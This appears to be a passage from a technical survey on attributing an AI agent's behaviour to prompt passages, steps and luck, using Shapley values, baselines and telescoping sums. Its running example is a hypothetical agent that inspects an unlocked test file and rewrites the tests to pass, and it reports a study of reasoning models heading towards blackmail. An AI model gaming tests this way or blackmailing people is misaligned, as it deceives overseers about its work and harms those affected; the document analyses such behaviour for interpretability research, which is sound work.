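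On this reading, two agents can produce the same runs equally often and still not be equivalent, because they may differ in what they would do after a step that neither ever takes. Forcing that step and resampling what follows would expose the difference. For attributions to steps, then, two agents are equivalent if they give the same probabilities to the next action after every history that the analysis can create, including histories that never arise naturally, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

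Replay needs an even stronger condition, because two agents with identical probabilities after every history can have different samplers and so receive different replay attributions. The axiom still holds formally, since replay treats the noise as an input and the two agents are different functions of it. But the attributions depend on the kind of internal detail that the axiom was meant to exclude. Haugh and Singal recommend reporting the full range of attributions across noise models, which restores invariance but makes the result less precise.

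For agents, a useful option between full resampling and full replay is to hold fixed what happened in the environment and resample the model's own choices. The file being unlocked is a fact about the run, and anyone can understand what it means to keep it unlocked. The noise behind a token has no such independent meaning, and users of hosted models usually can't recover it. With the file unlocked and step 3 resampled, the agent cheats with probability 0.75 if it has inspected and 0 if it has not. The inspection therefore has an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.375 under full resampling and 1 under full replay. This method always gives the same answer for two agents with the same probabilities.

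## What counts as the absence of an instruction or a step

Every effect calculated so far compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour when something is absent. For passage B, absence meant a prompt without that passage. For the inspection of the test file, some calculations assumed that the agent did not inspect the file, while others let it choose again, in which case it might well still inspect it. These choices of baseline change the shares, so an attribution that needed no baseline would be convenient.

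### Why there has to be a baseline

A method without a baseline would divide the score itself, rather than the difference between the score and a reference score. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that this conflicts with the dummy axiom. If a model returns the same nonzero number $c$ for every input, no player ever affects the output, so the dummy axiom gives every player a zero share and the shares sum to 0. But completeness without a baseline requires the shares to sum to $c$.

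One example is an agent that cheats in 30 per cent of runs whatever its prompt contains. Neither passage in the prompt affects that rate, but a method without a baseline would still have to divide 0.3 between them. A method with a baseline divides only the difference from the baseline score, which is zero because the baseline score is also 0.3.

The proof shows that a method must subtract something, but not what. The score on any reference prompt would work, and so would the average score over a thousand prompts, because a constant model gives every prompt the same score.

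### Removing a passage from the prompt

The simplest approach is to delete the passage, which assumes that the remaining text still makes a sensible prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) split prompts into three components, deleted each in turn, and counted how often the model's sampled answers changed. One prompt asked how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places 4 pieces a minute and the other half as many. The model gave the correct answer, 1, in all five samples. Once the puzzle's size and the rates were deleted, the question had no definite answer, yet the model still gave 1 in four of five samples. The resulting change rate of 0.2 makes the deleted figures look unimportant, but the model had probably guessed the answer without them.

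Integrated Gradients requires a baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text. They concede that this embedding is not a valid input, whereas a black image is. They defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so the zero vector represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. An analyst would have to check whether this holds for the model being studied.

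Another option is to replace the removed text with something neutral. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words of a question with the padding token, which normally fills unused space when a model processes several texts at once. This keeps the other words in their positions, but it assumes that padding in the middle of a question has no effect on the model.

Replacing a passage with ordinary words avoids that assumption, but the new words also affect the agent. Suppose the analyst replaces passage B with the sentence "tests are read-only". The agent then has less reason to look at the test file than if B were deleted, and inspects it with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2. The chance of cheating falls to 0.00625 with neither original passage and to 0.01875 with passage A alone. As a result, A's Shapley share falls from 0.125 under the deletion baseline to 0.106, and B's rises from 0.15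 to 0.1875.

B's share grows because permission to edit the tests differs more from a prohibition than silence does. A's share shrinks, even though neither passage A nor its baseline has changed, because passage A matters only when the agent has found an unlocked file, and this now happens less often in prompts without B. When players affect each other's contributions, changing one player's baseline can change every player's share.

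Even a replacement with the same meaning can change the output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model's answer changed in 14.9 per cent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Random sampling may account for some of these changes, but it is evidently hard to find a wording that has no effect of its own.

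The analyst can also use many replacements and average the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the shares against a set of baselines are the average of the shares against each one. If half the baselines delete passage B and half declare the tests read-only, A gets about 0.116 and B about 0.169. Averaging the baselines first and computing the shares once gives the same answer for linear models, but not in general.

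*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates one advantage of averages with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the baseline is the mean of the data, the shares do not depend on which gender is coded 1, whereas a baseline of zero would automatically give no share to whichever gender is coded 0. Averaging still requires choosing a distribution, and the same paper calls the criteria for choosing baselines unclear.

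### Removing a step

To define the absence of a step, we have to specify what the agent would have done instead. The table gives four answers for step 1 of the running example when both passages are in the prompt.

| Baseline | Chance of cheating at the baseline | Effect of inspecting | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | 0 | 0.375 | The run can continue without it |
| The agent's average action | 0.3 | 0.075 | The agent's usual behaviour is a suitable standard |
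| A named alternative, here not inspecting | 0 | 0.375 | This alternative was open to the agent |
| The optimal action, if the aim is to avoid cheating | 0 | 0.375 | People agree on the aim |

Three of the rows match only because the agent has two options. In a larger task, skipping a step, doing something harmless and doing the best thing would usually lead to different outcomes.

The gap between 0.075 and 0.375 follows from a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability of the action the agent took, $q$ the chance of the outcome after that action, and $q'$ the average chance after its other actions. The effect of the action against the agent's average is

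$$q-\bigl[p\,q+(1-p)\,q'\bigr]=(1-p)(q-q').$$

Here that is $0.2\times 0.375=0.075$. An agent that always inspects has $p=1$, so its inspections get zero attribution, however much harm they lead to. The more reliably an agent takes a harmful action, the less that action differs from the agent's average. The average action is therefore a good baseline for finding where a run departed from the agent's usual behaviour, but a bad one for judging the agent's habits.

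Macar and colleagues used such a baseline to study how the small model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They measured the effect of a sentence in the model's reasoning by how much the rate of "yes" decisions changed after the model wrote it. Some of the sentences that lowered this rate most described the candidate as overqualified. But a consideration that the model raised at the same point in every run would score close to zero, even if every decision depended on it.

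Discarding the redraws in which the agent does the same thing again removes the factor $1-p$. *Thought Anchors* does this by keeping only the replacement sentences that differ in meaning from the original. The filter matters less for plans and expressions of uncertainty, which the model tends to redraw differently, than for other kinds of sentence, which often come back much the same. In the running example, it raises the effect of inspecting from 0.075 to 0.375. The baseline is still an average, but only over the agent's other actions.

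### Removing part of a history

Removing a step leaves a gap in the record, so the later text may make no sense. Rescoring has the same weakness.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, avoid such gaps by revealing the history in order. They start with the first component, such as the user's request, and add the others one at a time. After each addition they compute the log-probability of the action they want to explain. The score of component $C_i$ for action $a$ is the gain

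$$g_i=\log P(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log P(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

A component is absent if it has not happened yet, so no history refers to a missing step. In one case, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. The method attributes the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. The drawback of this definition is that early scores depend on the probability the model assigns to the final action at moments when it would be out of place. In the running example, rewriting the tests directly after reading the prompt is impossible, so the log-probability at that point is minus infinity.

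Within an influential component, Qian and colleagues score each sentence $s$ by adding two quantities. One is the drop in the action's log-probability when they delete $s$ from the history $H$. The other is the log-probability given $s$ alone, minus the log-probability given all of $H$. The term for the full history appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\log P(a\mid s)-\log P(a\mid H\setminus s).$$

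One way to score a sentence's influence on an action is to take the action's log-probability given only that sentence and subtract its log-probability given everything else in the context. The agent saw neither of these contexts. A sentence with no influence would score the action's log-probability with no context minus its log-probability with the full context, which is usually well below zero. These scores can rank sentences, but an individual score is hard to interpret as that sentence's contribution.

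If the agent continues from an altered history, the new run may differ in length from the old one. A step in one run may then have no counterpart in the other, and the longer text has a lower probability simply because it has more tokens. Scoring only the outcome, such as whether the agent cheated before it finished, removes the need to match steps. Another solution is to keep the text fixed, so that each comparison involves only one length. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) generates a response to a prompt and to a named alternative, then computes the next-token probabilities for both responses under both prompts. Each response is natural under at least one of the prompts, though it may be strange under the other.

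An altered history may also be one that the model would never have produced. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the reasoning of models that were heading towards blackmail. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or other runs. Others came from the model itself, which they resampled at that point until it wrote something with the intended meaning. The sentences from outside the run had small effects on the outcome, while some of the resampled ones reduced blackmail by up to 100 per cent. The reasoning just after the insertion showed no effect in 24.5 per cent of cases for handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent for resampled ones. The two sets also differed in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of whether the model could have written the sentences. Still, an analyst who used a handwritten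 replacement as the baseline for a step could easily conclude that the step did not matter.

Removing an instruction mid-run raises the opposite problem, because its effects may already be in the text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They moved the first part of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Deleting the hint halfway through would therefore measure only its direct effect from that point on, and miss its earlier effect on the reasoning.

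### Interventional and conditional removal

When the baseline is a distribution, there are two ways to fill in the absent players. Let $x_S$ be the actual values of the players present, and $X$ a random input from the distribution. *Interventional* removal draws the absent players without regard to those present. *Conditional* removal draws them from the cases that match the players present:

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

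where $\bar S$ is the set of absent players. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree when the players are independent of one another.

Whether a player matters at all can depend on whether removal is interventional or conditional. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both variables are 0 or 1 and always equal. At the input $(1,1)$, the output exceeds its average by 1/2. Interventional removal attributes all of this to $x_1$, while conditional removal attributes 1/4 to each variable, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The same effect gave non-zero shares to the unused features in the diabetes model.

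Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal on causal grounds. An applicant's income and age may be related in the world, but a bank's program receives them as two numbers, and an analyst can change either one alone. The right way to find out what the program does with one number is therefore to change it and leave the other as it is.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional shares depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of share, and set the features to their average values in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. But the test heavily favoured it, because in a linear model the interventional share is exactly the change produced by setting a feature to its average.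 In their other experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit over related genes that the fitted model had dropped. Someone choosing genes to test in a laboratory cares more about the biology than about which of two similar genes the model used.

Each approach also has a technical drawback. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), interventional removal gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data, while conditional removal requires another model of how the features are related.

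In the running example, suppose half of all prompts contain both passages and half contain neither. The average chance of cheating is then 0.1625, which leaves 0.1375 to divide between the passages. Conditional removal gives each passage 0.069, since the presence of either one reveals the other. Interventional removal gives 0.0625 to A and 0.075 to B. A developer deciding which passage to cut needs the interventional shares. The conditional shares suit someone deciding which runs to monitor, because the two passages are equally good warning signs. Impossible inputs are a minor worry here, because a prompt with only one of the passages is ordinary.

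Both approaches fail for steps if the analyst keeps the later record. Interventional removal replaces the inspection with another action, which makes the record contradict itself. Conditional removal infers the action from the rest of the record. Only an agent that inspected could have found the file and rewritten the tests, so this restores the inspection with probability 1 and makes it appear to have no effect. Resampling the record from the altered step onward avoids both problems.

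### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Conditional removal has defenders among researchers who study agents. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, divide credit among the features of the situation an agent observes. They distinguish between explaining the agent's action, explaining the reward it goes on to collect, and explaining someone's estimate of that reward. Each needs its own definition of a missing feature:

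- For *behaviour*, the score is the probability of an action. When features are missing, it is the average probability over all the situations that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
- For *outcomes*, the score is the expected total reward. The agent acts on the known features whenever it is in the situation under study, and has full information everywhere else.
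- For *predictions*, the score is an estimate of the reward. Missing features make the estimate vaguer but leave the agent's actions unchanged.

In their example, a car follows road signs through two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so its expected score is 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second.

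At the first junction, the car always turns right. With neither feature, the probability of a right turn would be 0.5, the average over the two junctions. Either feature is enough to tell the junctions apart, so direction and distance each get +0.25 for behaviour. Both get 0 for the outcome, because a left turn there leads to the destination by an equally long route. Both get −0.25 for the prediction, because an observer who knows neither feature expects 8.5 points, while one who knows either feature correctly expects 8. The two features' shares are therefore positive, zero or negative depending on what the analyst is explaining.

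Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal because interventional removal would create signs that do not exist, such as one that points right and gives 2 miles. They think the agent's response to such a sign would have no clear meaning. They also reject placeholders, since an agent has no reason to treat a special value as missing information unless it was trained to. The same is true of padding tokens. But conditional removal cannot distinguish a car that reads only the arrow from one that uses both features, because both cars behave identically at the junctions they visit. Beechey and colleagues show that if the first car turns at random when it cannot see the arrow, the arrow should get 0.5 and the distance 0.

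Their definition for outcomes hides a feature only in the situation under study. A passage in a prompt remains visible to the model throughout a run, so the analyst also has to decide at which steps to treat it as absent, as with the direct and total effects of passage B.

### Rather than what?

No baseline is neutral for every purpose, so one could state a contrast instead of looking for a neutral baseline. The question "why did the agent cheat?" becomes "why did it cheat when the prompt contained passage B rather than a statement that the tests are read-only?" Janzing and colleagues similarly say that asking how far an input is responsible makes sense only once one has specified what the input would be instead.

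A realistic alternative works well as the baseline when someone has a real decision to make, such as a developer choosing between two drafts of a prompt or an operator deciding whether to block access to test files. The options already provide the contrast, and the shares describe the consequences of something that person might do. The alternative is also likely to be close to the actual text, which helps because distant baselines can distort the shares.

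An analyst can choose the contrast to get the answer they want. Suppose passage B is replaced with a sentence naming the folder that holds the tests, and the agent then inspects with probability 0.4. Passage A now gets a share of 0.15 and passage B gets 0.1, so the deadline in passage A looks like the main cause of the cheating. B had the larger share when the contrast was deletion or the read-only sentence. Someone who wanted to defend passage B could therefore pick the folder sentence without making any error in the calculation. A neutral baseline would prevent this if one existed, but the choice between deletion, padding and a zero vector gives an analyst similar freedom and makes it harder to notice. When the contrast is stated, readers can at least judge whether it is relevant. It also helps if the analyst chooses the contrast before seeing the shares, or reports results for several.

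A contrast in meaning also leaves the wording open, since there are many ways to say that tests are read-only and the agent may respond to them differently. Yang and colleagues say that every edit to a prompt makes incidental changes of wording along with the intended change. They recommend measuring how much the output changes under harmless paraphrases of similar length, and counting an effect only if it is larger than that. When they reanalysed a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same approach did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it does not simply erase small effects.

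A long run can contain thousands of sentences, too many for an analyst to choose a sensible alternative to each. Resampling each step from the model is a workable default for a first search. This also involves a contrast, between what the agent did and what it would usually have done at that point. The steps it picks out are candidates for more specific comparisons. It will miss any step the agent takes in every run, so the analyst has to look for habits separately, by forcing the agent to do something else.

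## Whether the shares should add up

Completeness requires the shares to sum to the score minus its baseline value. A loan application has only one such difference, but an agent's run has several. In the running example, the two passages raise the chance of cheating from 0.025 to 0.3, so the shares in an attribution to the prompt should total 0.275. An attribution to the steps takes the prompt as given and explains why this run ended in cheating when most runs from the same prompt do not. The actual outcome counts as 1, so these shares should total 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The shares in an attribution to the prompt and the steps together should total 1 − 0.025 = 0.975.

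Calling a method complete therefore means little unless we say what its shares add up to. Some published methods are complete only for a total that few people would ask about, and others rescale their shares to reach a round total.

### The telescoping identity

The steps of a run can always receive shares that add up exactly. Let $Y$ be 1 if the run ends in cheating and 0 if it does not. Let $V_0$ be the chance of cheating before the first step, and $V_t$ the chance given everything up to and including event $t$, where an event is either an action by the agent or a response from the environment. After the last event the outcome is settled, so $V_T=Y$. The outcome is then the starting chance plus every later change:

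$$Y=V_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(V_t-V_{t-1}).$$

A step's share is the amount by which it changed the chance of the outcome. The shares form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate values cancel as they do in the Shapley value, so they add up to the total change in that chance over the run. This holds for every individual run, whatever its length, and doesn't require smoothness or independence.

Researchers already measure these changes in language models. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares the probability of a correct answer just before and just after each token, and calls tokens that change it sharply "pivotal". The developers made training data by pairing a token that raised the probability with one that lowered it at the same point. They used binary search to locate pivotal tokens with less computation, but this method is sure to find them all only if the probability moves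 mostly in one direction. It can miss a stretch of text in which the probability falls sharply and then recovers, because the net change is near zero.

### Skill and luck

The identity treats the agent's actions and the environment's responses alike. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate them. For example, suppose two people each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers, and one wins. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but every choice had the same expected prize, so the success came from the draw. Pan and Schölkopf model the draw as the action of an imaginary second agent, which they call nature.

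Let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected total after the agent takes action $a$ there. The agent's contribution at a step is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the amount by which its action beats its own average. Nature's contribution is

$$B(s,a,s')=V(s')-\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,a\bigr],$$

the amount by which the next situation $s'$ beats the average of those that could have followed. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the total reward $G$ of a run is

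$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_t\bigl[A(s_t,a_t)+B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\bigr].$$

The agent's terms add up to the total in a deterministic environment, where every $B$ is zero. In a random environment, the $B$ terms make up the difference between the agent's terms and the total. For the lottery winner, $A$ is zero and $B$ equals the whole prize.

Pan and Schölkopf assigned credit for past runs in order to train agents faster. Their method learns $V$, $A$ and $B$ from recorded runs, requiring $A$ to average zero over the agent's possible actions and $B$ to average zero over nature's possible responses. The solution is unique if the recordings cover every possible transition often enough, which is hard to achieve for an agent that can write any text.

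### The whole account of one run

In the running example, the account starts from a prompt with neither passage and tracks the chance of cheating until the agent cheats.

| Part of the run | Chance of cheating afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither passage (baseline) | 0.025 | |
| Passages A and B | 0.3 | 0.275 (A 0.125, B 0.15) |
| Agent inspects the test file | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| File is unlocked | 0.75 | 0.375 |
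| Agent rewrites the tests | 1 | 0.25 |

The baseline of 0.025, the prompt's share of 0.275 and the steps' share of 0.7 add up to 1 because the steps' share is measured from 0.3, where the prompt's share ends. Within the prompt, the Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the passages. The steps follow the order in which they happened, and whether that order is fair to each step is a separate question.

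Inspecting the file gets only 0.075 because the prompt had already made it likely, and the prompt gets the credit for that. The second agent from earlier inspects the file in every run. Its prompt also gets 0.275 and its steps also get 0.7 in total, but inspecting gets 0, the unlocked file gets 0.3 and the decision to cheat gets 0.4.

The largest share, 0.375, goes to the environment for the unlocked file. The agent's two decisions together get 0.325. An attribution that didn't count the environment as a player would have to drop the file's 0.375 or assign it to something else, most likely the agent.

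"Luck" is a loose name for this share. The permissions on that file were a matter of chance to the agent, but somebody may have set them or forgotten to. An operator who reads the account can decide to lock every test file, which would end the cheating.

Such an operator would learn nothing from averages. With both passages in the prompt, four kinds of run are possible:

| Run | Frequency | First decision | File | Last decision | Sum |
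|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not inspect | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Inspects, file locked | 0.4 | 0.075 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Inspects, unlocked, does not cheat | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.375 | −0.75 | −0.3 |
| Inspects, unlocked, cheats | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

Each of the three columns of shares must average zero when weighted by frequency, because $V_{t-1}$ is already the average of the values that $V_t$ can take. Someone who averaged the shares over a thousand runs would find that the file's permissions contributed nothing.

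Variances do not cancel in this way. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) measures the role of chance in a game by how much the expected outcome varies with the chance events alone. In the running example, the agent cheats in 60 per cent of runs if the file is unlocked and in none if it is locked. Whether the file is locked accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.21, or 43 per cent. The agent's choices alone account for 0.06, and the remaining 0.06 comes from the interaction between the two.

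Cloud and Laber warn against reading the chance component as a measure of luck. In 150,000 hands of poker against the program DeepStack, the cards explained between 0 and 2 per cent of the variance in profit per hand for most players. Much of the rest came from the players' own randomised choices. Rock, paper, scissors has no chance component, even though the result is a matter of luck when both players pick at random.

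The same is true of a language model, which draws each token at random. The final 0.25 in the account of the run is the difference between the agent's 0.75 probability of cheating and the certainty once it had cheated. In Pan and Schölkopf's terms this would count as skill, though another draw from the same model might have gone the other way. It makes sense to attribute the draw to the agent, since the model set the odds, but the figure does not measure intention.

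### What the agent could have known

An agent rarely sees the full state of its environment. It sees a transcript. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the split to this case by replacing the situation $s$ with the history $h$ of everything observed so far. The luck term becomes

$$B_t=r_t+V(h_{t+1})-Q(h_t,a_t),$$

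again without discounting, where $r_t$ is the reward at that step. It now covers both the reward and the next observation, since the agent could predict neither with certainty. Both terms still average zero and the total is still exact.

An account based on the agent's history counts luck when the agent learns of it, which may be long after it happened. Suppose the file in the running example was unlocked before the run began. The account based on the agent's history is still the one above, but an investigator who counts the file's status from the start gets a different one. Knowing the status raises the chance of cheating from 0.3 to 0.6, so luck gets 0.3. Inspecting then raises the chance to 0.75 and gets 0.15, twice its share in the account above. Finding the file unlocked gets 0 because the status was already counted, and cheating gets 0.25. Both accounts total 0.7. The history is the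 better basis for judging the agent's decision to inspect, because the agent had to decide without knowing whether the file was locked.

Luck also needs its own entry in the attribution because agents learn from their records, and an agent that credits a lucky success to its last action will overrate that action next time. Some agents write themselves a lesson after a task and read it before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested whether luck in one task affects the next decision through these lessons. In an exploratory breakdown by model, it did for six of eleven, most strongly for Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect was small or absent in the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

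### Exact sums of wrong shares

The telescoping sum depends only on its first and last values, so the total is the same whatever the values in between. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that the chance of cheating after an inspection is 0.6. The shares become 0.3 for inspecting, 0.15 for the unlocked file and 0.25 for cheating. They still total 0.7, so they satisfy completeness despite the error.

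This indifference is an advantage in poker research. Researchers subtract an estimate of luck from each result so they can compare players over a limited number of hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) credits Zinkevich and colleagues with proving that the corrected results have the right average however poor the estimates of each position's value, as long as the probabilities of the chance events are correct. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) also removed the variation due to players whose strategy is known, which could cut the number of hands needed for a statistical conclusion by more than a factor of ten.

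In the running example, subtracting the file's share from each run's outcome leaves the average at 0.3 but lowers the variance from 0.21 to 0.0975. An evaluator could then measure the agent's rate of cheating to the same precision with fewer than half as many runs. Poor estimates of the intermediate chances would only make this reduction smaller. They do more harm in an attribution, because the changes in those chances are the result people want.

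Estimating those changes for a long text is hard. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) runs rollouts from every token position to find tokens in mathematical reasoning where the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. The compute required grows with the square of the length, and the paper describes the raw changes as statistically unreliable. If the true chance is 0.5 throughout and each position gets 100 rollouts, two neighbouring estimates typically differ by about 0.06 from noise alone. Across a thousand tokens that had no effect, the absolute values of the shares would add up to about 56, while the shares themselves would sum to close to zero, as completeness requires.

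Even that sum is exact only if the analyst stores each estimate and uses it for both neighbouring steps. The Shapley value needs the same precaution when a model's outputs are random, and Naudot and colleagues work out which axioms four methods keep in that case:

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new output for every comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, one stored output per group of players | Yes | Yes | Yes |
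| Shapley values within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Removal of one player at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

The sliding window saves time by varying only a few neighbouring players at once and leaving the others in place. In a counterexample with four players and a window of two, the shares add up to 1.25 instead of 2. Two interchangeable players get 0.5 and 0.25 because one is at the edge and so belongs to fewer windows.

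Storing outputs makes the shares sum to the difference between two *measured* scores. Suppose 100 runs with each of the four prompts in the running example produce 3 cases of cheating with neither passage, 7 with A only, 11 with B only and 28 with both. The Shapley shares are then 0.105 for A and 0.145 for B, which sum to exactly the measured difference of 0.25, although the true difference is 0.275. Naudot and colleagues caution that storage can make the model look less random than it is. More runs per prompt bring the shares closer to their true values, but they do not make the sum exact if the analyst draws new outputs for every comparison.

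The ticks for symmetry and dummy also need care, because Naudot and colleagues read these axioms as conditional on the measurements. Under their reading, a sentence's share is zero if adding it never changes the measured score. But when outputs are random, adding an irrelevant sentence will nearly always change the measured score a little, so the sentence gets a small share, with or without storage. Bookkeeping can guarantee only completeness, while symmetry and dummy hold for the model itself only as far as the estimates are accurate.

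### Completeness by rescaling

Any list of positive numbers adds up to 1 if each number is divided by the total. Normalising a list this way doesn't show how much of the behaviour its items explain, but the result looks the same as a list whose shares have been proved to add up.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use rescaling to trace influence through a model's reasoning. Their method, CAGE, addresses a fault in earlier methods, which scored the prompt's direct influence on each generated sentence but ignored how generated sentences influence one another. CAGE first applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated sentence, with all earlier text as players. It then replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the influences on each sentence are non-negative and sum to 1.

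If $A$ is the matrix of these direct influences, the influence along all routes is

$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers routes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forward in the text. Suppose an answer depends 0.4 on the first sentence of the prompt and 0.6 on a sentence of reasoning, which itself depends equally on the first and second sentences of the prompt. The first sentence of the prompt then gets $0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$ and the second gets 0.3.

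The prompt's shares always total 1 for each output sentence, so they total 2 for a two-sentence output. These totals don't measure how much any score changed. Even if the prompt barely affected a sentence, CAGE would still assign it shares of influence over that sentence that total 1.

Replacing negative scores with zero also hides negative influence. A third passage in the running example might forbid changes to the tests and make cheating less likely without preventing it. A developer would want to know that the passage worked against the outcome, but with its negative scores set to zero, it looks the same as a passage the model ignored. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can carry valuable information, but they found that passing them along many steps led to exploding values and repeated changes of sign.

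The CAGE paper compared the method with older ones in two kinds of test. The first used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and counted how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most. This measure gives higher scores to more even shares, though the model may not have used the sentences evenly. The second kind deleted the sentences with the highest shares and measured how quickly the probability of the original answer fell. CAGE did better in every comparison, with average gains of 11 to 16 per cent depending on the data.

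These results mostly support following influence through the intermediate text, with less support for making it sum to 1. Walker and Ewetz removed the division that enforces this sum in a test on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B. When the underlying method deleted sentences, CAGE improved the main deletion score from 0.241 to 0.186 (lower is better), and the version without the division reached 0.212, about half of the gain. When the underlying method combined attention with Integrated Gradients, the version without the division scored slightly better than CAGE. Rescaling can be a sensible way to stabilise a ranking, but the resulting numbers are relative weights and should be labelled as such.

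The same account can include some shares that provably add up and others that are scaled to do so. In the simulated sepsis case described earlier, a different action by the clinician would have raised the chance of successful treatment by 0.82. Triantafyllou and colleagues split this into 0.374 that runs through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 that runs through the patient's condition. Measuring each route separately, with the other held as it was in the actual case, does not generally give two numbers that sum to the total. They therefore let the later decisions respond first and the patient's condition second. The intermediate value then cancels, as in the telescoping identity, so the two parts provably sum to the total. To divide the 0.446 among the patient's successive states, they measure how much each state reduces the uncertainty about the effect, then scale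 these figures to sum to 0.446.

### Adding up over time

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* divides an overall indicator, such as the intensity of discussion of a topic, among the agents at each time step. Adding these shares up over time preserves completeness, as the paper states, but the total is an unexpected one. If $f(z_t)$ is the indicator at time $t$ and $f(z^0)$ its baseline value, the shares at each step sum to $f(z_t)-f(z^0)$. Over $T$ steps they sum to

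$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(z_t)-T\,f(z^0).$$

If the indicator has a baseline of 0 and is 5, 6 and 6 on three successive days, the shares total 17, although the final value is 6 and the change over the period is 1. An agent whose activity never varies receives the same credit each day. The axioms hold for a score that sums the daily levels. This score suits questions about total activity over a fortnight, but not questions about how the population reached its final state.

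The paper also proposes adding up all agents' shares at each step to find when a phenomenon turned. By completeness, that sum equals the indicator minus a constant, so it adds no information to the curve, although dividing each step's level among groups of agents does.

Attributing changes instead of levels fixes this problem. Subtracting an agent's share on one day from its share on the next gives numbers that sum over agents to the day's change, and over both agents and days to $f(z_T)-f(z_1)$, the change since the first day. As the paper says, a large share still does not imply counterfactual causation.

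### When a complete method does not add up

The proof that Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness assumes that the score changes smoothly along the path from the baseline to the actual input. Many language models violate this assumption. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. As the input moves along the path, the router switches experts and the output jumps. Gradients don't capture these jumps. For example, a function that is 0 below one half and 1 above it has a gradient of zero wherever the gradient exists, so Integrated Gradients attributes none of the change from 0 to 1 to the input.

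Nguyen measured the residual on the OLMoE model with 60 questions. The residual is the gap between the sum of the shares and the actual change in score, as a percentage of that change. The median residual was 56 per cent with 20 points along the path, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200, so more computation did not reliably reduce the residual. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the actual input, the median fell smoothly from 37 per cent at 50 points to 17 per cent at 200. Freezing the router also slightly changes what is being measured, since at the baseline it uses experts that the real model might not have chosen.

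The residual behaved more regularly on Steerling, a diffusion model that fills in the words of a text in an order determined during generation. For the base version, it was 26 per cent at 128 points and 18 per cent at 256. For the version trained to follow instructions, it fell to 13 per cent at 2,048 points, with small rises along the way. The two architectures differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the order of generation, but a method with a proof of completeness did not come close to an exact sum on either one with a realistic amount of computation.

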